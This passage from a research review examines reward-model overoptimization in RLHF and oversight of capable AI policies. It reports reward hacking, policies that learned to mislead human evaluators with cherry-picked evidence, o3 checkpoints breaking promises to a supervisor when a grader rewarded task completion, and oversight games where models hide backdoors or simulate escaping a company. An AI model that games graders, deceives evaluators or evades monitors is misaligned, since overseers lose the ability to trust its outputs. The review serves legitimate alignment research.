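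4. Optimize the policy against the new reward model, then start again.

The version of the assumption in which the reward model is updated relies on this retraining loop. Each reward model needs to be accurate only for the policy changes that happen before the next reward model replaces it.

### An early use of the loop

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. The reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and the researchers suspected that this was because they had too little data there. So in each round they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, and trained new reward models and policies on all the data. This added 22,000 comparisons to about 96,000 earlier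 ones on helpfulness. Because RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, they collected comparisons of replies from several versions of the policy at once.

A controlled test compared two policies trained with the same settings and equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's data came entirely from the original model, while the other's came in equal parts from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and this benefit did not come from having more data. But because the mixture also included best-of-n samples, the test does not show how much the weekly updates contributed.

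Even with retraining, the reward model's scores were not fully reliable and still did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from the weekly policies. Agreement may have fallen because a policy's outputs become harder to tell apart as it improves.

Developers now use the loop selectively. DeepSeek, for example, used it for its proof grader but not for R1's reasoning tasks.

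### What k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of retraining. With one reward model, the gold reward is d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

Since ln(d/k) = ln d − ln k, the k rounds together give

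d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round gives. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at 20 nats with a gold reward of 1.8. Two rounds covering the same distance would reach 3.0, and four would reach 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

The prediction is based on the assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that two rounds of d = 2 leave the policy at d = 4. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on their finding that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

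The formula cannot hold for very short rounds. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the formula with the values above predicts that rounds of less than about 0.13 nats would yield more gold reward than a perfect reward model could deliver. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds but did not know what that number was.

Because k appears only alongside β, retraining helps with the errors that β captures, which are mostly failures on unfamiliar outputs. For example, new comparisons can teach the reward model that extreme length doesn't make an answer better. Under the formula, retraining doesn't reduce the errors that α captures, such as random noise in the scores of ordinary outputs, because every new reward model has them too. In practice, the coefficients may not stay constant. A growing dataset may reduce some of this noise, which would make retraining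 help more than the formula predicts, while harder comparisons could make it help less. Retraining also doesn't correct errors in the judgments used to train the reward model.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with synthetic judgments. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Nearly all setups used eight random seeds.

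The researchers trained each new reward model on only the latest comparisons, a sample from all rounds, or all the comparisons collected so far. They also tried combining reward models from different rounds. Each round, the policy started from its original weights, its weights at the end of the previous round, or a blend of its weights from the beginning and end of the previous round.

Retraining the reward model clearly helped when the policy restarted each round. With the first reward model, the gold reward fell sharply and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training on all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. With small reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone, but combining them helped more at 160 million parameters. Most of the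 improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup.

Part of this improvement may come from having more data. By the fourth round, the best setup had four times as many comparisons as in the first, and the first round's 1,000 were fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The setup that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons is more informative because it had the same amount of data in every round. It also improved substantially on the first round, which suggests that comparisons of the newer policies' outputs were more useful.

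When training continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs. Blending the weights led to steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A better reward model may therefore not be enough to restore a policy that has already deteriorated.

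Wolf and colleagues never fitted the βd ln k formula, which assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay constant. Their best setup violates both assumptions. The policy returned to its starting point each round, so the distances did not add up. α and β must also have changed, because otherwise every round would have repeated the first one's curve. Instead, the gold reward rose because the reward models improved. The setup that continued from the previous policy is closer to the one Gao and colleagues described, but its rounds continued after the gold reward peaked. The experiment is good evidence that retraining helps, but the formula remains untested for short rounds that stop before the peak.

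### Looking for errors before the policy finds them

The ordinary loop corrects an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it. Adversarial training looks for errors deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy at NVIDIA to find responses that a target reward model overrates. This adversarial policy's reward was

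target model's score − λ × second model's score,

provided that the target's score was above the starting policy's average for that prompt. They set λ between 8 and 12 so that the policy would look for responses the second model considered very bad, rather than ones both models liked to different degrees.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of the pairs they checked for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter one and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to responses without punctuation. In a synthetic experiment, the attack succeeded on every test prompt, while ordinary overoptimization produced such errors on fewer than 8%.

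The researchers paired about 1,000 of these responses with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary ones as better, and retrained the reward model without new human judgments. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic test, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterward. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely reflected the improvement, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%.

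Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The attack also cannot find a response that both reward models overrate, so the reward model may still have errors when the attack eventually fails.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Its most heavily trained reward model did worse than the original on ordinary test data, yet an AI judge preferred the policies trained against it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a related method that alternates between training the policy and training the reward model against it. They warn that the two models may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

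### Updating the reward model without new judgments

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, call retraining a reward model at every iteration "computationally prohibitive" and propose R2M, a method that needs less computation. R2M passes the policy's internal activations for each response to the reward model, which combines them with its own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the small layers that combine this information and produce the score.

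The table shows results for a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, an automated, length-adjusted comparison of chatbot replies. The policy's win rate before reinforcement learning was 22.9%.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Policy activations added, no retraining | 24.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained, no policy activations | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The activations helped only when the reward model learned to use them. On a summarization task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while retraining the scoring layer alone lowered it to 66.9%.

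R2M's weakness is that it learns from its own scores. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If it overrates long responses, this training can reinforce the mistake. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose to 78.6%, from 72.3% for the fixed reward model, a gain that Huang and colleagues attribute to information in the policy's activations. But those comparisons came from a standard dataset, not from the optimized policy, so the gain is weak evidence about the errors that optimization exploits.

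### Penalties and rubrics that change during training

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties to correct its errors as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and writes at most one new penalty for a habit the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every response against the current penalties, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

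They trained one policy to reply to counseling patients and another to write short stories, with separate benchmarks to measure quality.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Neither word is a fault in a single response, so a judge that evaluates one response at a time could easily miss the problem. The method depends on the language model detecting such patterns and classifying them as undesirable.

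Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviors Dynalize had discovered. The policy still hacked the new reward model, and adding Dynalize again improved performance. Correcting the known errors was therefore not enough, presumably because the policy could exploit others.

Rubrics can change during training too. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took responses that had earned credit on a rubric criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. One cause is loose wording. If the criterion is that a response "considers" a patient's location, a general remark about regional differences may earn credit, even though the rubric's author wanted the model to ask where the patient lives.

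MetaRubric revises the wording of its grading rubric after each stage of training, using the policy's latest responses. A revision may clarify a requirement but not change it, since the rubric could otherwise drift toward whatever the policy already does. Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it improves agreement with held-out reference judgments and passes a review of its meaning. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than with a static grader. But the method also includes stricter grading and an extra reward based on factual questions, so the revisions may explain only part of the gain.

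### When a perfect grader looks useless

Developers also need to know when to retrain a grader. A natural check is whether its scores still predict success on the current policy's outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this check can be badly misleading when success depends on more than one condition.

Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the required format, and one grader checks only the format. The developer measures how well this grader's scores predict overall success using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. Let q be the share of failures that have the right format.

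A perfect format grader gives 1 to every answer in the right format and 0 to every other answer. A success always scores 1, so it beats a failure in the wrong format and ties with a failure in the right format. Therefore

AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

Before training, the policy often gets the format wrong. Suppose a grader detects the right format perfectly but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If 16 of every 100 failures have the right format, the grader's AUC is 0.92. Once the policy has learned the format, almost all its remaining failures are wrong answers in the right format. If 97 of every 100 failures have the right format, the AUC falls to 0.515, barely better than chance, although the grader has not changed.

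Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on school mathematics problems. Training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%. The format grader's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the grader was still 99.5% accurate on answers in the wrong format. In an engine-design task where q was 0.97, an imperfect grader had a higher AUC than a perfect one (0.532 against 0.515). By chance, the imperfect grader's scores contained a little information about the other condition, and because q was so high, this raised its AUC more than its mistakes lowered it.

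A developer who trusts the low AUC may retrain a grader that already works. To test the consequences, the researchers had language models design programs to process heart signals within a device's time and memory limits. The original grader recognized violations of these limits perfectly. The table shows the retrained graders' AUC for separating designs that met the limits from those that did not, measured on outputs from the original Llama policy.

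| Retraining data | Neural network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 |
| New outputs, labeled by whether they met the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 |
| The same, plus outputs from the original policy | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining the graders on labels for overall success taught them the wrong task, because each grader was supposed to check one condition. When the researchers used these graders to filter 16 candidate designs, violations rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. Correct labels helped, but the improved policy produced so few violations that the retrained decision trees could no longer detect them. The fix is to keep old failures in the training data and test each grader on its own condition.

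This problem arises only when developers judge a grader for one condition by overall success. The experiments also used small classifiers, not language models, and did not continue training a policy against the retrained graders. Still, the advice to keep old failures fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that training on data from all rounds works best. It is also a reason to be cautious about dropping a penalty as soon as the policy stops triggering it, since the behavior may return.

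### How many labels, and how soon

The number of labels per round varies widely. Anthropic's 2022 loop collected an average of about 4,400 comparisons a week, while Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic comparisons per round for a very small policy. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training an agent to build towers in a simulated world. For the first round, people annotated 55,000 episodes of people interacting with the agent.

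Rare failures take even more work to find. A developer has to check about 120 failures to find 100 answers in the wrong format when q is 0.16, and about 3,300 when q is 0.97. Keeping old failures avoids most of this work for known errors, but there are no old examples of new kinds of error.

Labels also have to arrive before the policy has moved too far. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary policy training took about 12 hours, and in Baldo and colleagues' runs, quality declined within 200 steps. If human comparisons take a week, the developer has to stop training and wait for them. Each round then needs its own stopping point, so retraining the reward model shortens the distance the policy moves before each stop but doesn't remove the main difficulty of limiting optimization, which is deciding when to stop.

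Automated methods are faster but still require computing power. In Bukharin and colleagues' setup, two rounds of adversarial training raised the total from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered human feedback during training infeasible for most open-source groups, so they trained a preference model on public datasets to replace human labelers. This model can label new outputs immediately, but the training loop can then correct only the errors that the model detects.

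## When the policy is more capable than its evaluators

Retraining a reward model works only if someone can tell which of the policy's new outputs are better. Evaluators may be unable to tell once the policy is more capable than they are. A more capable policy may also find more of the reward model's errors, or work out what the reward model scores highly without trial and error. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the policies in these experiments outdo their evaluators only on particular tasks or when the evaluators are short of time.

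### Do more capable policies exploit a reward model more?

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The results were similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion.

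The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, so the same gap between proxy and gold reward was a larger share of its apparent gain. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 1.5 for the smaller policy and 1.2 for the larger one, and the gold reward rises by 0.5 less than the proxy for both. Then a third of the smaller policy's apparent improvement is illusory, compared with 42% of the larger policy's.

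Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they thought the trends might break abruptly once policies can manipulate the proxy.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that the true reward sometimes drops abruptly as policies grow. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. They trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as policies grew. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a particular size, which they call a phase transition.

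In one of these cases, the policy controls cars joining a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the cars on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are traveling at 30 meters per second and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 27, the average speed is 27. If the waiting car never moves, the average is 19 × 30 / 20, or 28.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though that car never completes its commute.

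The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the settings, even for the trained policies, so a positive correlation did not protect against a loss of true reward. But more capable policies did not always earn less true reward. In the Atari game, larger policies rewarded for surviving without shooting usually earned more of it because they flew better.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. The detectors' AUC ranged from 45% to 89%, where 50% is chance. Each of the three detectors they report fell below 60% on at least one task.

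The two studies are compatible. Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and the smallest may have been unable to carry out the harmful strategy at all. Gao and colleagues compared only two pretrained language models, one five times the size of the other, so they could not have detected a threshold above the larger size. The more recent rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues have the same limitation. They tested policies of three sizes, which exploited a weak grader about equally. Pan and colleagues' results show that a fixed flaw can become harmful suddenly as policies grow, but because their rewards were hand-written formulas, we can't infer how often learned reward models have such flaws.

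### Policies that model their grader

A policy can exploit a reward model without having a concept of one, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. A policy that understands it is being graded could instead predict what the grader will reward and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

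Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A policy that always skips difficult tests is hacking, but it may just be following a narrow habit. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. The OpenAI summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

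Such reasoning is weak evidence, because models can act on beliefs they never write down and do not always act on those they do. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs and measured what happened to the behavior:

1. They chose two interchangeable behaviors, such as building a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
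2. They generated thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops.

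If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The users' opposite preference is essential because, without it, a model might infer that users want whatever the grader wants and switch to comprehensions to please them. Fine-tuning also keeps the preference out of the prompt, where a capable model might recognize a test.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

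### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each other party, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

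A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
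|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said its developers preferred a completed task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

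The trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Differences between the sets of documents could bias any one gap, but they cannot easily explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness that the model had not put into words.

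A reward-seeking policy is a problem even for an accurate reward model. The policy earns full reward wherever it predicts the grader correctly, so training cannot distinguish it from a policy that shares the developers' aims. The two policies behave differently where the grader is wrong or absent. Gao and colleagues' curves may also poorly predict the behavior of a reward-seeking policy, since it could immediately exploit an error it had predicted.

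### Is reward what the policy is after?

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by the alignment researcher Alex Turner that training a policy on reward does not, in general, make it optimize for reward. In the training methods used for language models, reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, those computations were probably about trash, so the robot becomes more inclined to deal with trash. Training strengthens computations about reward only if the policy already performs them and they contribute to its actions.

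Turner rejects the common argument that training must produce reward-maximizers because it selects policies for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as picking up trash. The same argument would imply that evolution made people care above all about spreading their genes. Turner also distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all observed reward hacking is of the first kind. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

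Critics object that even a simple training algorithm can produce a policy that plans toward reward. Turner has since acknowledged a gap in the original argument, because language models learn about graders and rewards in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about them from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. But he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a policy that both tries to influence the reward signal and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

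The o3 results come close to refuting part of this prediction. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint put keeping its promise ahead of the task 91% of the time. But it might have had other reasons to be honest, and it did not tamper with the reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers policies that seek approval only as a means to something else. Turner's argument is a good reason not to infer reward-seeking just because a policy was trained on a reward, but the o3 experiment measured reward-seeking directly and found that it grew. The accuracy of a reward model depends less on the policy's ultimate motive than on whether the policy acts on predictions of the grader's mistakes.

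### Labels from misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes errors harder for human evaluators to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

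The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used either a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments or a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too little data to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

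They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had 3 minutes per question or 10 per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
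|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three setups, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle fallacies. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

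The programming result is less surprising than the others because its reward was built around a known weakness in how the evaluators worked, whereas the question-answering rewards came from ordinary human judgments. The models were not superhuman, however, and people without time limits had established the correct answers. More time would therefore probably have prevented many of the evaluators' mistakes, but it would not help when nobody can establish the answer.

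Training the next reward model on these evaluators' labels would have made matters worse. After the policy was trained against the general reward model, the evaluators accepted about 70 of every 100 wrong answers in the comparison. A probe used for internal monitoring did no better than chance here, although it had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in another model. AI evaluators can be misled too. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to deceive a 120-billion-parameter grader.

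### The case that evaluation is easier than generation

The best argument for the superhuman version of the assumption is that evaluators only need to recognize good work, not produce it as well as the policy does. Jan Leike, an author of the 2018 reward-modeling agenda, makes this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Most computer scientists believe some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

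Research is harder to judge, but Leike points to an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. However, even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right.

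AI assistance can extend people's judgment. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, critiques written by a language model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. The model was not superhuman, and the task was not hard for people. Recursive reward modeling relies on this kind of assistance. Leike does not expect it to work indefinitely, but it only has to work until AI systems can do useful alignment research under supervision.

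Leike also gives counterexamples. Signing your name is easier than detecting a forged signature, and consumers cannot judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment. The most important caveat is about work designed to deceive. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

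A commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding research strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Leike replies in part that if people cannot evaluate alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, since nobody could recognize a good proposal. But reviewers could judge people's proposals reliably and still misjudge a policy's, because a researcher usually submits a few honest attempts, whereas optimization searches for whatever scores highest.

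The principle is safest where an exact procedure checks the output. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that sound verifiers that are easy to run and withstand optimization exist only in formal domains, such as proofs, program execution and games with fixed rules. Leike's hypothetical example of a safe and useful system was a theorem prover whose proofs a computer can check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a program verifier as the main source of reward, along with an integrity audit that could overrule it. Success on the DafnyBench benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Such a reward can keep working for a policy far more capable than any human programmer, but a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, and someone still has to judge whether that specification captures what people want.

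### Can graders keep up with policies?

Many tasks have no formal specification, so the case for learned graders depends on whether they improve along with policies. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) argues that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily, and that building reliable checks has become the harder problem. Users often cannot state some of their requirements until they see a solution that doesn't meet them.

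According to the Qwen team, a good check must be cheap enough for training, faithful to what people want and robust to optimization. Most existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent. AI graders are cheap and can be faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve, and that verification must change with them.

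Their experiments also give reasons for optimism. The team added an AI judge to filter out badly specified tasks and a monitor to look for cheating in the agent's actions. Across three versions of a software benchmark, the rate of passes by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of honest passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have mistaken a large improvement for a decline. Any hacks the researchers missed would presumably count as honest passes.

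These results support updating the checks, but they do not show that every fixed reward must fail. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every interesting question about every program. A developer can avoid this limit by accepting only programs that come with a checkable proof. The team's first point, that people's intentions are incomplete, is the more practical obstacle.

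A grader may not need to be a stronger model than the policy. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model check its own outputs by comparing several attempts, challenging points on which they agree and gathering evidence from files and tools. On five benchmarks of workplace tasks, revising outputs using this evidence raised average performance by more than six points over a single attempt. This is good evidence that a model can evaluate better than it generates on the first try. But the experiment used the checks to select and revise outputs, not to train the model, so it did not test whether the checks would stay accurate if a policy were trained to satisfy them.

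A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* makes a broader version of this argument, saying that capabilities have improved smoothly and that current models are both fairly capable and well aligned, so developers can use them to monitor the next generation. This plan works only if each generation can oversee a somewhat stronger one and errors don't build up along the way.

### Oversight across a capability gap

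In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how likely such a chain is to succeed. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among the players. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping from a company.

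Each model received separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. The chance that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

The researchers then examined how these ratings rise with general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. In three of the games, overseers gained more from general ability than opponents did. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more. Smarter models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding them.

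In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success for a final system 400 points of general ability above the first overseer at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

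A simple case of the model shows why more steps may not help. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to an overseer's or opponent's skill in the game, and the total gap in general ability is 400 points. The overseer's head start is its lead in the game over an opponent of the same general ability.

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
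| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The head start measures how much easier it is to catch a bad output than to produce one that escapes notice, so it puts a number on Leike's principle. Oversight usually succeeds even in one step when the head start is large. If there is no head start, dividing the gap into smaller steps only adds chances to fail. The success of recursive oversight therefore depends mainly on the task, and developers may do better to redesign the task in the overseer's favor than to add more levels.

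The four percentages are not forecasts for reward models. The opponents were instructed to defeat oversight, so real policies may be less hostile, but real policies may also be better at exploiting the overseer because they train against it and the opponents did not. A lost game is final, whereas a developer who notices a bad reward can retrain the model. The experiments also used models from early 2025 or before, and newer models may differ in their relative skill at attack and defense.

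### Robustness against the policy being trained

A grader can be more capable than a policy on average and still have weaknesses that the policy can exploit. Adam Gleave argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) that most alignment plans use helper models to train or check a main model, and that these plans will fail if the main model exploits the helpers. The risk is highest when a helper supplies the reward, because training then directly favors any output that exploits the helper. Giving the evaluators an AI assistant does not help against outputs that fool both the evaluators and the assistant.

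The main evidence that capability does not bring robustness comes from Go. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won 97% of its games despite using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on other Go programs, and on KataGo even when it searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires. This casts serious doubt on the hope that graders will become reliable simply by improving along with policies. KataGo remained easy to exploit even though it had surpassed every human player in a game where withstanding opponents is the whole objective.

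Defenders of reward modeling reply that ordinary training is not much like an attacker searching freely for weaknesses. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can search, and retraining can correct the reward model's errors on the exploits that turn up, as in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments. Gleave's side answers that deliberate adversarial training has made models more robust but not secure, so there is little reason to expect better results from retraining on exploits that happen to turn up in ordinary training. The policy may also find new exploits faster than people can label them, and people cannot supply corrective labels at all for outputs too complex for them to judge. Evaluators could avoid rewarding errors in such cases by answering "I don't know", but they would first have to recognize those cases.

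In 2023 the FAR.AI essay estimated a 20% chance of solving this kind of robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of solving it afterward, and a 35% chance of never solving it. These estimates are subjective, and a solution in the essay's sense only has to prevent attackers from causing a catastrophe, so smaller exploits may remain. Gleave favors research on alignment methods that still work when the helpers are exploitable. Training a policy to imitate examples is less risky than training it on a learned reward, because the policy has little incentive to exploit anything. But imitation alone reaches only about human-level performance.
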